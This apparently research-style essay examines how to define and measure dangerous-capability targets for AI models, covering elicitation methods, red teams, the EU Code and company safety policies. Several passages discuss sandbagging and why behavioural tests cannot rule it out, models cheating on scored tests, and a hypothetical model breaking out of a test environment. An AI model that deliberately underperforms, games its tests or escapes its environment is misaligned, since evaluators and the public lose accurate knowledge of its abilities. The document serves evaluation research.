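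Even a strong model can do badly with unsuitable agent software, although the choice of software sometimes affects newer models' scores less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on software tasks, depending on the agent software used, while the scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which the agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with Codex CLI but 51.3% with another agent program, CORE-Agent. One difference was that the model tried to read answers from images of figures in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex CLI. This often failed when the model resorted to it after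 abandoning the paper's original code.

### The best method overall or the best for each task

The three definitions pick one method and apply it to every task. An evaluator could instead pick the best method for each task and then average the results:

- best single method: the maximum over m of the average of s(m, x)
- task-by-task best: the average over x of the maximum over m of s(m, x)

The task-by-task best is never lower, because it can always use the best single method on every task. Computer scientists who choose between programs for hard search problems have long made the same distinction. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey of that field, calls the best single program the single best solver and the problem-by-problem best the virtual best solver, or oracle. *ASlib* (2015), a library of test problems for such choices, defines both with formulas equivalent to the two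 above. The word "virtual" is a useful reminder that the oracle assumes advance knowledge of which program will do best on each problem.

The following example uses invented success rates and a set of tasks split into two equal halves, with all tasks in each half equally difficult.

| Method | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 45% |
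| D | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Suppose an evaluator lists methods A and B but leaves out method C, which is known and within budget. A year later, someone invents method D. The verdict at a threshold of 50% depends on which methods are considered and how the evaluator combines them.

| Methods considered | Best single average | Verdict | Task-by-task best | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35% | Below | 55% | Above |
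| A, B and C | 45% | Below | 55% | Above |
| A, B, C and D | 65% | Above | 65% | Above |

Method C raises the best single average by 10 points but leaves the task-by-task best unchanged, because it is not the best method on either half of the tasks. Method D is the best on both halves, so the best single average and the task-by-task best are equal. The model did not change during the year, so its any-method target was already at least 65% on the day of the original test, although nobody could have known that then.

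To reach the 55%, an attacker would have to recognise which half every task belongs to, and use method A on the first half and method B on the second. If the attacker recognises the half correctly with probability q, the expected score is 15% + 40% × q. Guessing at random gives 35%, no better than one method alone, and reaching 50% requires choosing correctly seven times in eight.

Real tests show similar gaps. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five agent programs, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software issues. The best program solved 147 (49%), and the five between them solved 184 (61%). The combined result would have exceeded a 50% threshold, but the best program's result would not. Two programs with equal scores can also succeed on different tasks. In the CORE-Bench study, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Between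 them, the two programs solved 38, and a third program solved the remaining one.

Choosing the right method in advance is harder. In *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 761 tasks each, using six ways of organising a model's work, such as answering directly, planning first, or alternating between reasoning and tool use. GPT-5's best single method solved 61.8% of the tasks, while an oracle that picked a successful method whenever there was one solved 74.1%. The gap for the other three models was between 19 and 24 points. They then trained a router, a small program that chooses a method based on the text of the task. With the router, the four models solved an average of 53.1% of the tasks, only 2.8 points more than with the best fixed method.

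The oracle figures also overestimate the task-by-task best, because each method ran only once on each task and the oracle counts every lucky success. Five copies of one unreliable method would appear to outperform a single copy, although the true task-by-task best would be the same.

An attacker who can recognise a success doesn't need a router and can run several methods on each task. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares four agent programs on 33 cybersecurity challenges. The best two programs solved 15 each, and the four together solved 17. Running all four in sequence took 91.5 hours and cost $8,841, while the cheaper of the best two took 18.4 hours and cost $1,713. When the programs ran in parallel and shared their findings, they solved 19, two more than they had solved separately, so the combination had become a new method.

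Part of the benefit of combining methods comes from the extra attempts. In the invented example, running methods A and B once each solves 61.5% of tasks, if their failures are independent. Running method B twice solves 55.5%. Most of the improvement over 35% therefore comes from the second attempt, and only 6 points come from using a different method.

The simplest approach is to treat every router or combination as a method in its own right, with its own cost, and to define each target by the best single method in this wider sense. Results from the best method for each task then show how much a perfect router could gain. The statement must also specify whether a combination counts as known when its parts are known but nobody has put them together.

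### What counts as a method

Without limits on the methods allowed, the any-method target would be close to 100% for almost every model. A method could include the solution in the prompt, pass the work to a stronger model, or retrain the model until little of the original remains. Unlimited attempts would have the same effect on any task that the model sometimes solves. The set U therefore needs limits, such as a ban on supplying solutions and caps on attempts, computation and training data. The same limits must apply to the known methods, or K will no longer be a subset of U.

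Further training is the hardest part to limit. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already accessible behaviours more likely from training that makes new behaviours accessible. Imitating very good demonstrations can teach a model something it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what was already there. A rule that allowed imitation and banned reinforcement learning would therefore misclassify some cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal framework for telling the two kinds of fine-tuning apart, and calls understanding this difference essential for capability evaluation.

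For a misuse test, though, a cap on resources may matter more than the distinction between eliciting and teaching. An attacker who can train a model to do the missing step for $500 can get the capability for that amount, whether the training counts as eliciting or teaching.

Agent software raises a similar question about where the capability lies. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can carry out every step of such software may still be unable to represent the computation the steps perform together. In that case, the model and the software jointly produce the success. This is a problem for researchers comparing what two models have learned, but much less of one for evaluators concerned with attacks, because attackers can use software too.

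### What test results can establish

| Target | What test runs provide | What a verdict of "below" also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-method | An estimate with a margin of error | Nothing about methods outside the list |
| Dated | A lower bound | An assumption that the search missed no much better known method |
| Any-method | A lower bound | An argument that does not rest on failed tests |

To estimate the fixed-method target, the evaluator runs every listed method on the tasks. The evaluator still has to choose between the benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy that NIST distinguishes, but there are standard ways to estimate both. Test runs can also put an upper bound on a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails a task 128 times out of 128. If its chance of success were more than about 2.3%, 128 straight failures would happen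 less than 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.023)^128 ≈ 0.05. The bound applies only to that task under that method, and a different prompt could succeed on the first attempt. When there are several listed methods, the highest observed score tends to overstate the best method's true score, and the estimator has to allow for this.

For the dated target, let δ be how many percentage points higher the best known method scores than the best method the evaluator tested. If the tested methods reach 35%, a verdict of "below 50%" is correct only if δ is less than 15. In the invented example, adding only method C makes δ 10, so the verdict is still correct. If a perfect router between methods A and B also counts as known and within budget, δ is 20 and the verdict is wrong. Estimating δ requires evidence about the search for methods, which more runs of A and B would not provide.

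No such search is possible for the any-method target, since it would have to include methods that do not yet exist. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability as well as possible. Some tasks have a built-in upper limit on success, though breaking into a company's network does not. For example, a model that has one chance to guess a random 128-bit encryption key succeeds with probability 2^−128, whatever the prompt.

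### The partition-theory argument

Under-elicitation is the usual explanation for the missing upper bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) instead explains it by what the evaluator can observe. The paper assigns the evaluator and the model each a partition, which divides all possible inputs into groups whose members that party cannot tell apart. Its main assumption is that a system's reply depends only on which of its own groups the input falls into.

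A model that can distinguish every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, and perhaps more, can ignore any extra distinctions and answer exactly as a less discerning system would. Suppose instead that the model cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, and that no reply is acceptable for both. The model must answer them identically, so it will fail at least one if the evaluator tries both.

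Mahran illustrates this with a judge who marks worked solutions only by their final digit. The twenty possible inputs pair each digit from 0 to 9 with either valid or flawed reasoning. For each input, the model must return a solution that the judge cannot tell apart from the original. One model checks the reasoning and another ignores it, but both always return a valid solution with the right digit, so the judge cannot tell which of them can spot flawed reasoning. A third model, which misreads 8 as 3, gives the same reply to both digits and so fails on one of them.

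A pass therefore shows that the model draws at least the distinctions the evaluator draws. A failure shows that it cannot draw one of them only if the model is cooperative, which Mahran defines as passing whenever its powers of discrimination allow. A second judge who reads the reasoning would make the test more demanding, but an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot tell a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it perfectly. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behaviour alone needs the assumption of cooperation to show that a model lacks an ability.

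The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The model carries nothing over from one question to the next, and the same input always gets the same reply. Where replies involve chance, the random seed counts as part of the input.
- The evaluator tries every input, or at least both members of any pair the model confuses. Mahran acknowledges that trying everything is infeasible.
- The imitation is exact. The model must know how the weaker system behaves and be able to compute its replies. The proof shows that suitable replies exist, but not that a real model could find them or would want to.
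- The model itself does not change during the test. Fine-tuning it or adding noise to its weights produces a different system, which the result on perfect imitation does not cover.

The result is also about distinguishing inputs, not about skill. A program that copies its input distinguishes every input from every other but may be unable to do anything else.

The exclusion of fine-tuning matters because elicitation methods can include further training. Mahran reviews experiments in which researchers trained models to hide an ability unless they received a password, and fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it. In other experiments, covering 17 combinations of model and benchmark, noise in the weights always raised the scores of models told to underperform. The partition theory therefore shows that prompting and scoring alone can't rule out sandbagging, meaning deliberate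 underperformance by a model under test, but not that sandbagging will defeat every elicitation method. Even a cooperative model's score would not be an upper bound on the any-method target, because the model could still fail for lack of a tool or a better prompt.

Sandbagging lowers the fixed-method target itself, because s(m, x) is the model's actual chance of success under method m. If a model deliberately fails under every listed method, an accurate estimate of this target will be low and can mislead readers about what the model could do.

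### Arguments for and against each target

The fixed-method target is the easiest to defend as a measurement, because anyone with the annex can repeat the test and readers can compare two models tested with the same list of methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration. A fixed-method target at least identifies that configuration.

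But whoever writes the list can strongly influence the result. A developer who wanted a low score for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench could have listed CORE-Agent alone and reported 51%. Having a regulator write the list would remove the developer's influence, but the list would still become outdated. Readers may also forget the qualification and remember only that the model "cannot" do the tasks.

The dated target is closer to what an evaluator of misuse wants to know. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can elicit, not everything the model could do in principle. The dated target has a definite value on the stated date, even if the evaluator has not found it. Its weak point is the word "known", because some attackers may know methods that evaluators don't. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs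 but may not match government attackers, whose abilities are secret. Evaluators may have a version without safety training, or fine-tuning access that outsiders lack, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Restricting the target to published methods makes the search easier to check but leaves out the unpublished methods of the most skilled attackers.

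The any-method target comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "capability". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper distinguishes this competence from performance on a given occasion. On that account, failure under two listed methods is weak evidence that the system lacks the capability. The any-method target also covers a risk that the dated target can miss. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned AI system acting on its own might use abilities that human evaluators failed to find.

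Critics can reply that a target nobody can estimate is useless. If no test can show that a model is below the threshold, a developer who adopts the any-method target must either treat every model as dangerous or ignore the rule. Both sides can cite ICH, which requires that reliable estimation be possible, a requirement the any-method target plainly fails, but also rules out letting the method of analysis determine the question. When planners fall back on the effect of a treatment policy because they cannot estimate a more relevant effect reliably enough, ICH recommends that they also present the more relevant effect, along with its limitations. This supports the any-method target only partly, because those planners have at least a doubtful estimate to present, while a capability evaluator has only a lower bound.

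The better defence of the any-method target is that people can reason about a quantity they cannot estimate from test runs. If the evaluator drops the target and reports 35%, nothing in the report prompts readers to ask whether a later method could add 15 points. If the evaluator keeps it, the developer can ask how much new methods have raised scores on similar tests in the past and decide how large a margin to leave. Barnett and Thiergart likewise say that protection must go beyond the capabilities a model has demonstrated, although nobody can be certain how far. A developer who expects later methods to add 10 to 20 points might reasonably add safeguards at a measured 35%, but would have to defend that expectation as a judgement about future research, because test scores alone cannot justify it.

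## Matching the target to the decision

The developer of Model M is deciding whether to add safeguards, and the blank in its statement should contain the methods that matter for that decision. The following steps are a proposal for working out which methods those are:

1. Name the people who might misuse the model, with their skills and budget.
2. Describe the access they will have, from a chat window to a copy of the weights.
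3. State when the decision ends, or when someone will next review it.
4. Find out whether the developer can reverse the decision, and what a reversal would undo.

People and access determine which methods belong in K, the set of known methods. The duration and reversibility of the decision determine its date, t.

### People and access

Suppose that three methods are known on the day of the test. The figures are invented, and Model M's threshold is 40%.

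| Method | Cost per task | What an attacker needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published agent software | $50 | An interface | 28% |
| Unpublished agent software | $400 | An interface, and the skill to write the software | 36% |
| Fine-tuning on solved intrusions | $300 | A fine-tuning service or the weights | 43% |

For a hobbyist with $100 per task, the target is 28%. For a team of specialists with $500 per task who can use the model only through an interface, it is 36%. If the same team can also fine-tune the model, the target rises to 43% and crosses the threshold. A developer who keeps the weights secret and offers no fine-tuning can justify leaving out the 43% figure, but only until it launches a fine-tuning service or someone steals the weights.

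"Skilled attackers" is too vague to settle what belongs in the set. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. The glossary of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, describes one class of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. They also already have major attack infrastructure. The Code uses this description to set standards for protecting model weights from theft, but an evaluator could also use it for elicitation. By that standard, $500 per task may be far too little, because an attacker who wants to get into one particular network can spend the whole €1 million there.

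When several kinds of attacker matter, the evaluator can either pool their methods or state a target for each kind. Separate targets are more useful to a developer who can give different customers different access.

If a company builds the model into a product with a fixed prompt, fixed tools and no free-text input, attackers can't change the method, so a fixed-method target may be sufficient. At the other extreme, if the developer is worried about what the model would do on its own initiative, the attackers' skills and budget don't limit the methods.

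### Duration and reversibility

A test on 1 November 2026 can cover only elicitation methods known by then. If the developer will not review its decision until 1 May 2027, attackers have six more months to find better ones. Withdrawing the model might take another two weeks, so the target's date should be 15 May 2027. The evaluator has to forecast how much the methods found between the test and that date will add.

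A target can rise without a new invention. If the specialists in the example publish their software in February and its running cost falls to $80, the hobbyist's target rises from 28% to 36%. Few companies commit to monitoring for such changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve AI developers for SaferAI. Ten scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation.

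If the developer can never withdraw the model, the decision has no end date, and the dated target becomes an any-method target within the resource limits the evaluator has set. Many decisions are only partly reversible. Closing an interface stops further use, but it doesn't recover stolen data or disable malware the model has already written.

### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which covers elicitation, applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. Several of the Code's phrases imply different targets.

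| Phrase in the Code | Methods covered | Implied target |
|---|---|---|
| "at least state-of-the-art techniques" | Those at the forefront of research when the test takes place | Dated |
| "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | Those available to the attackers in the provider's risk scenario | Dated, with limits on skill, budget and access |
| "match the expected use context" | Agent software and tools planned for the model or used with similar ones | Fixed-method, once someone lists them |
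| "full range of its capabilities" (glossary) | Those that could produce any performance people are likely to attain | Close to any-method |

The state-of-the-art duty is the easiest for an outsider to check, because a regulator can compare the provider's methods with published research. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted practice among providers, so a provider cannot meet the duty just by doing what its competitors usually do. The duty to match misuse actors depends on a scenario the provider writes. A provider that describes only unskilled attackers makes that duty easy to meet, but must still use state-of-the-art techniques.

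The second duty can be harder to meet than the first when the attacker is a government with secret methods. The evaluator could add a margin to allow for these methods, but Appendix 3.2 gives no rule for choosing one.

The Code is more concrete about resources, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that lower the score. Where appropriate, evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards. These provisions make under-elicitation less likely, but they don't show how much remains.

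Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* A provider that relies on the Code therefore has a practical reason to record which phrase its evaluation was meant to satisfy. A test that matches the expected product might provide little information about what a skilled attacker could do.

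### What the companies promise

Companies usually say they aim to measure what a model can do with any elicitation method. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, lists "full capability elicitation" among the features that company policies share, meaning testing in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. The policies' detailed provisions tend to be narrower than that aim.

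Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still described as the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), commits it to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities". But the framework's thresholds refer to particular users. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold concerns help for novices with a basic technical background, and one version of the Critical threshold concerns help for experts. A target for novices should leave out methods that only an expert could devise, unless experts have published them.

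OpenAI's High threshold compares the novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic suggests a similar baseline for novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both companies give a date for the baseline but not for the elicitation methods.

OpenAI does address later methods in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with EU and Californian law. The framework treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", and adds safety margins. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a similar clause from the older document. In both, OpenAI uses a test of known methods to reason about what any method could elicit.

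Yet in the same governance framework, OpenAI writes that some evaluations "can help rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. A lower bound alone cannot rule that out. The two statements are compatible if the evaluation uses tasks much easier than the dangerous one, because a model that cannot find a simple vulnerability probably cannot carry out a whole intrusion. But a low score on the easy task may also result from under-elicitation, so the argument still depends on how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the capability.

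OpenAI has acted on this kind of uncertainty. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason to act fits an any-method target well, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever believes the model is below the threshold.

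Anthropic has changed its policy's target. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an early version specified details such as using 1% of compute for elicitation, which works like the budget in a dated target. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how further research would raise performance. It explained that specific methodologies could become outdated. Anthropic also admitted at the time that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

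Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but the policy doesn't set a level of elicitation effort. It describes the attackers in more detail than most policies do. One threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic also recommends that developers' safety arguments cover theft of the weights as well as use of their products. An evaluator who follows that recommendation has to include fine-tuning, even if the developer doesn't sell it. The policy therefore implies a target tied to particular attackers and a date, but it doesn't specify the date or the elicitation effort.

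The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", which Stelling and colleagues criticise because it links them to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term. The figures the company reports about its tests are more definite, and they describe a fixed-method target. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes 10 to 50 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

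Stelling and colleagues graded how well each company's framework supports the claim that its elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match attackers. OpenAI received 90%, well above its overall score of 33%. Anthropic and Microsoft each received 75%, and five of the twelve companies received 0%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy and does not apply to the current text. The graders assessed only written commitments, and they checked that a process was present without judging its quality. A company could score well by listing many techniques without specifying which target they serve.

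The wording of developers' frameworks may soon matter more. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could check a promise to match a described attacker much more easily than a promise of "significant effort."

### A red team that stands in for attackers

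Developers cannot easily verify that an evaluation matches attackers' methods when attackers keep those methods secret. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes comparing people instead of methods. The developer hires a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and gives it the same kind of access attackers will have. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result should be an upper bound on theirs.

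Let R be the red team's best success rate and A the best that the attackers could reach. If A ≤ R and R is 35%, the attackers' best rate is at most 35%, which is below Model M's threshold of 40%. The any-method target could still be far higher, but we now have a reason, which test runs alone could not provide, to think that the relevant attackers don't have a much better method.

In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers the likely pool of such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. To assess whether the team's results are an upper bound on what the terrorists could achieve, the developer compares the two groups' labour and skills, which is easier than listing every method the terrorists might try.

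Evaluators have to compare a red team with the whole pool of attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups work separately and each has a 5% chance of finding a crucial method. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%. A red team with a 60% chance would be much more likely to find it than any single group, but less likely than the 50 groups combined.

The comparison also depends on how long each group works. One hundred contractors working for the Code's 20 business days contribute 2,000 person-days. Twenty attackers working full time for two years, at 250 days a year, contribute 10,000. The contractors may be more skilled, but the developer would have to argue that their skill makes up for supplying only a fifth as much labour.

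Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to test such a comparison instead of assuming it. The company aimed to find jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards, at least as well as the several hundred outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. This is better evidence than a comparison of job titles, but it concerns safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, not the model's underlying capability, and bounty hunters may be less able than the most dangerous attackers.

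Redwood Research's argument requires a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Better agent software or training methods can make the same weights more dangerous, and a developer probably cannot hire a team that outmatches "the entirety of the ML research community". Lone attackers rarely produce such advances themselves, but they can read about them. The red team can stay ahead of those attackers if it reads the same publications and keeps working, but a result from last year does not account for advances published since.

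The remedy is to treat a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed ones. The developer tests under conditions at least as favourable to attackers as the present ones, then repeats the test as methods improve. Forecasts can help cover the time between tests. Redwood Research adds that the software must remain secure on the developer's servers, because otherwise the developer cannot respond to a bad result.

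### Public weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, and the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

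The 81% estimate applies to the methods used in that test. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can now train the model further, including on cyberattack material from other sources. That training might recover some of the missing 9.5 points, all of them, or more.

None of this would affect the verdict if the threshold were 50%, but if it were 85%, the score from the fixed method would fall below it. Publishing the weights would then be safe by that standard only if nobody ever found a way to add four points. Moonshot could not reverse publication, and it published the weights twelve days after release, which gave outsiders little time to look for such a way first.

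If Moonshot had kept the weights on its own servers, it could retest the model in six months and respond to a higher score by adding filters, restricting accounts or closing the interface. It can still retest Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the result could warn network defenders and inform the decision about its next model, but the company cannot recall copies of the released weights. The European Commission can restrict market access, but that would not delete the copies either.

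The blank in Model M's statement therefore needs different text for each kind of release. For an interface that the developer will review in six months and can close within two weeks, it could read:

> every method that a team of ten cybersecurity professionals could know by 15 May 2027 and use through the interface, without fine-tuning, for at most $500 per task

For public weights, it could read:

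> any method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, that costs at most $500 per task and does not supply the solution

Even the $500 limit is less strict for public weights than it looks. If computing keeps getting cheaper, $500 will buy more attempts and more training every year, and the statement has no end date.

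## Counting refusals, cheating and other events during the test

The evaluator of Model M still has to write the annex on refusals and cheating. Its rules can change a result as much as a new elicitation method can. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated how long a task an OpenAI model could handle, and got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours from the same set of runs, depending only on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

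### Which events need a rule

Before the test, an evaluator can sort most of the likely events into intercurrent events, which need a strategy, and missing data, which need a rerun or a statistical model.

| Event | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Intercurrent event | The score reflects willingness as well as ability |
| Cheating | Intercurrent event | The scorer's verdict no longer shows whether the model did the task |
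| Suspected sandbagging | Intercurrent event, but hard to detect | The score reflects withheld effort |
| Tool failure during a run that continues | Intercurrent event | The score partly reflects the broken tool |
| Exhausted budget | Usually an ordinary failure | The budget is part of the elicitation method |
| Crashed server | Usually missing data | The result would have been meaningful, but nobody obtained it |

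ICH lets planners define an event by its reason, size or timing, provided that investigators record those details accurately. Stopping a drug because it is toxic and stopping it because it doesn't work can be two different events. Similarly, a model that stops because the task is harmful has refused, but one that stops because it can't find a vulnerability has failed. Planners don't need a rule for minor disturbances, such as a single missed dose of a long-term medicine, which is ICH's example, or a command that times out once and works on the second try.

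Running out of budget needs a rule only if the test plan doesn't already state the budget. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. METR compared budgets by counting unfinished runs as failures, and found that the model's performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. If an evaluator stops a run early because the project has run out of money, the result is missing, because nobody knows how the run would have ended.

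A crash counts as missing data only if the model didn't cause it. Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (2025), make a similar distinction for trials. They accept leaving out follow-up at Ukrainian sites after February 2022, because the war had nothing to do with the treatments. They object to ending follow-up when blood cancer patients are hospitalised with COVID-19 in a trial of a drug that suppresses the immune system, because the drug could affect the risk of hospitalisation. By the same reasoning, a run lost to a power cut at a data centre can count as missing data. But if a server runs out of memory because the model started too many programs, excluding the run would remove one of the model's own failures.

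### The five strategies

The treatment policy strategy uses the outcome whether or not the event occurred. In ICH's example, a patient's final measurement counts even if the patient took additional medication. In a capability test, this means keeping whatever the scorer recorded, so a refusal counts as a failure and a cheat that fooled the scorer counts as a success. The strategy can't handle patients who die before the final measurement, because they have no value to use. Similarly, a refusal in a pass-or-fail hacking test still has a result, but a refusal in a test that rates the quality of a written protocol leaves no protocol to rate.

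Under a hypothetical strategy, the planners ask what the outcome would have been in a specified scenario where the event did not occur. In ICH's main example, a trial must offer additional medication for ethical reasons, but the planners want to know what the drug's effect would have been if that medication had not been available. An evaluator can ask how often a model would succeed if it did not refuse, or if the test environment had no flaw to exploit. ICH sees limited interest in some scenarios, such as how patients would have done if they had kept taking a drug they could not tolerate. Similarly, an evaluator would learn little from asking how a model would have done without its own mistakes.

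A composite variable strategy makes the event part of the outcome. In ICH's example, a patient who stops a drug because of toxicity counts as unsuccessfully treated. Evaluators do the same when they mark every refusal or cheat as a failure, regardless of the original score. They could also define success more broadly. For example, a model that breaks out of a hacking test and into the evaluators' own computers has cheated, but marking the run as a failure would omit its most important result, which is that the model can break into computers.

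The while on treatment strategy uses the outcome up to the event. ICH gives the example of terminally ill patients who take a drug for their symptoms until they die. The trial estimates how well the drug controlled those symptoms before death. In a capability test, the evaluator could record how many stages of an intrusion the model completed before it refused. A model that maps the network, finds a vulnerability and then declines to exploit it would get credit for two stages. The result does not measure the model's ability in the later stages, which may be the dangerous ones, so readers also need to know when the refusals happened.

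A principal stratum strategy restricts the population to those who would experience the event, or to those who would not. One of ICH's examples is the severity of infection among patients who would become infected after vaccination. Suppose an evaluator compares elicitation methods A and B on 100 tasks. The model refuses 20 tasks with method A, 30 with method B, and 40 with at least one of them. The principal stratum is the 60 tasks it accepts with both. The 80 tasks accepted with method A and the 70 accepted with method B are partly different tasks, and ICH warns against making the equivalent comparison with patients.

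A principal stratum is easier to identify in a capability test than in a trial, because an evaluator can run both methods on every task. If the model refuses a task only some of the time, though, the evaluator needs several runs to establish which tasks belong to the stratum.

Several strategies can make sense for the same event, as they did for rescue medication in the invented diabetes trial. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* describes a composite option for a similar case, a pain trial in which some patients take forbidden painkillers. The analyst could give these patients the worst score.

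Few trial investigators say which strategy they chose. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* found at least one intercurrent event in 242 (95%) of the trials it reviewed. The reviewers could work out how the analysts had handled these events in only 125 trials, and only four of those stated a strategy. Some of the unstated choices were strange. In 19 of the 24 trials with deaths, the analysis in effect estimated what would have happened if nobody had died.

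### One hundred runs, four answers

Suppose a model makes 100 runs at a set of hacking tasks, with these invented results.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Honest success | 30 |
| Honest failure | 40 |
| Refusal | 15 |
| Cheat that the scorer accepted | 10 |
| Server crash | 5 |

The crashes had nothing to do with the model, so the evaluator excludes those runs, although rerunning them would be better. That leaves 95 runs. The evaluator then repeats the 15 refused runs with a version of the model that does not refuse, and the 10 cheating runs in a repaired environment. Nine of the refused runs and four of the cheating runs succeed when repeated.

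| Calculation | Result | Strategy | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and cheats count as failures | 30/95 = 31.6% | Composite | How often does the model agree to do the task and do it honestly? |
| Scorer's verdicts stand | 40/95 = 42.1% | Treatment policy | How often does this test record a success? |
| Refusals and cheats discarded | 30/70 = 42.9% | None of the five | How often did the model succeed when it happened neither to refuse nor to cheat? |
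| Refusals and cheats replaced by reruns | 43/95 = 45.3% | Hypothetical | How often would the model succeed if it did not refuse and could not cheat? |

The model is below a 40% threshold on the first calculation and above it on the other three. Those three results are close together only by chance. If all 15 refused runs had succeeded when repeated, the hypothetical result would have been 49/95, or 51.6%. If none had, it would have been 34/95, or 35.8%. The results of the other three calculations would have stayed the same, because they don't use the reruns.

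Discarding runs gives the same answer as assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, 42.9% of the time. In the reruns, the model succeeded on 60% of the tasks it had refused and 40% of those it had cheated on. A real model's success rates might well differ in this way, for instance if it refuses the attacks it is best at and cheats when it is stuck.

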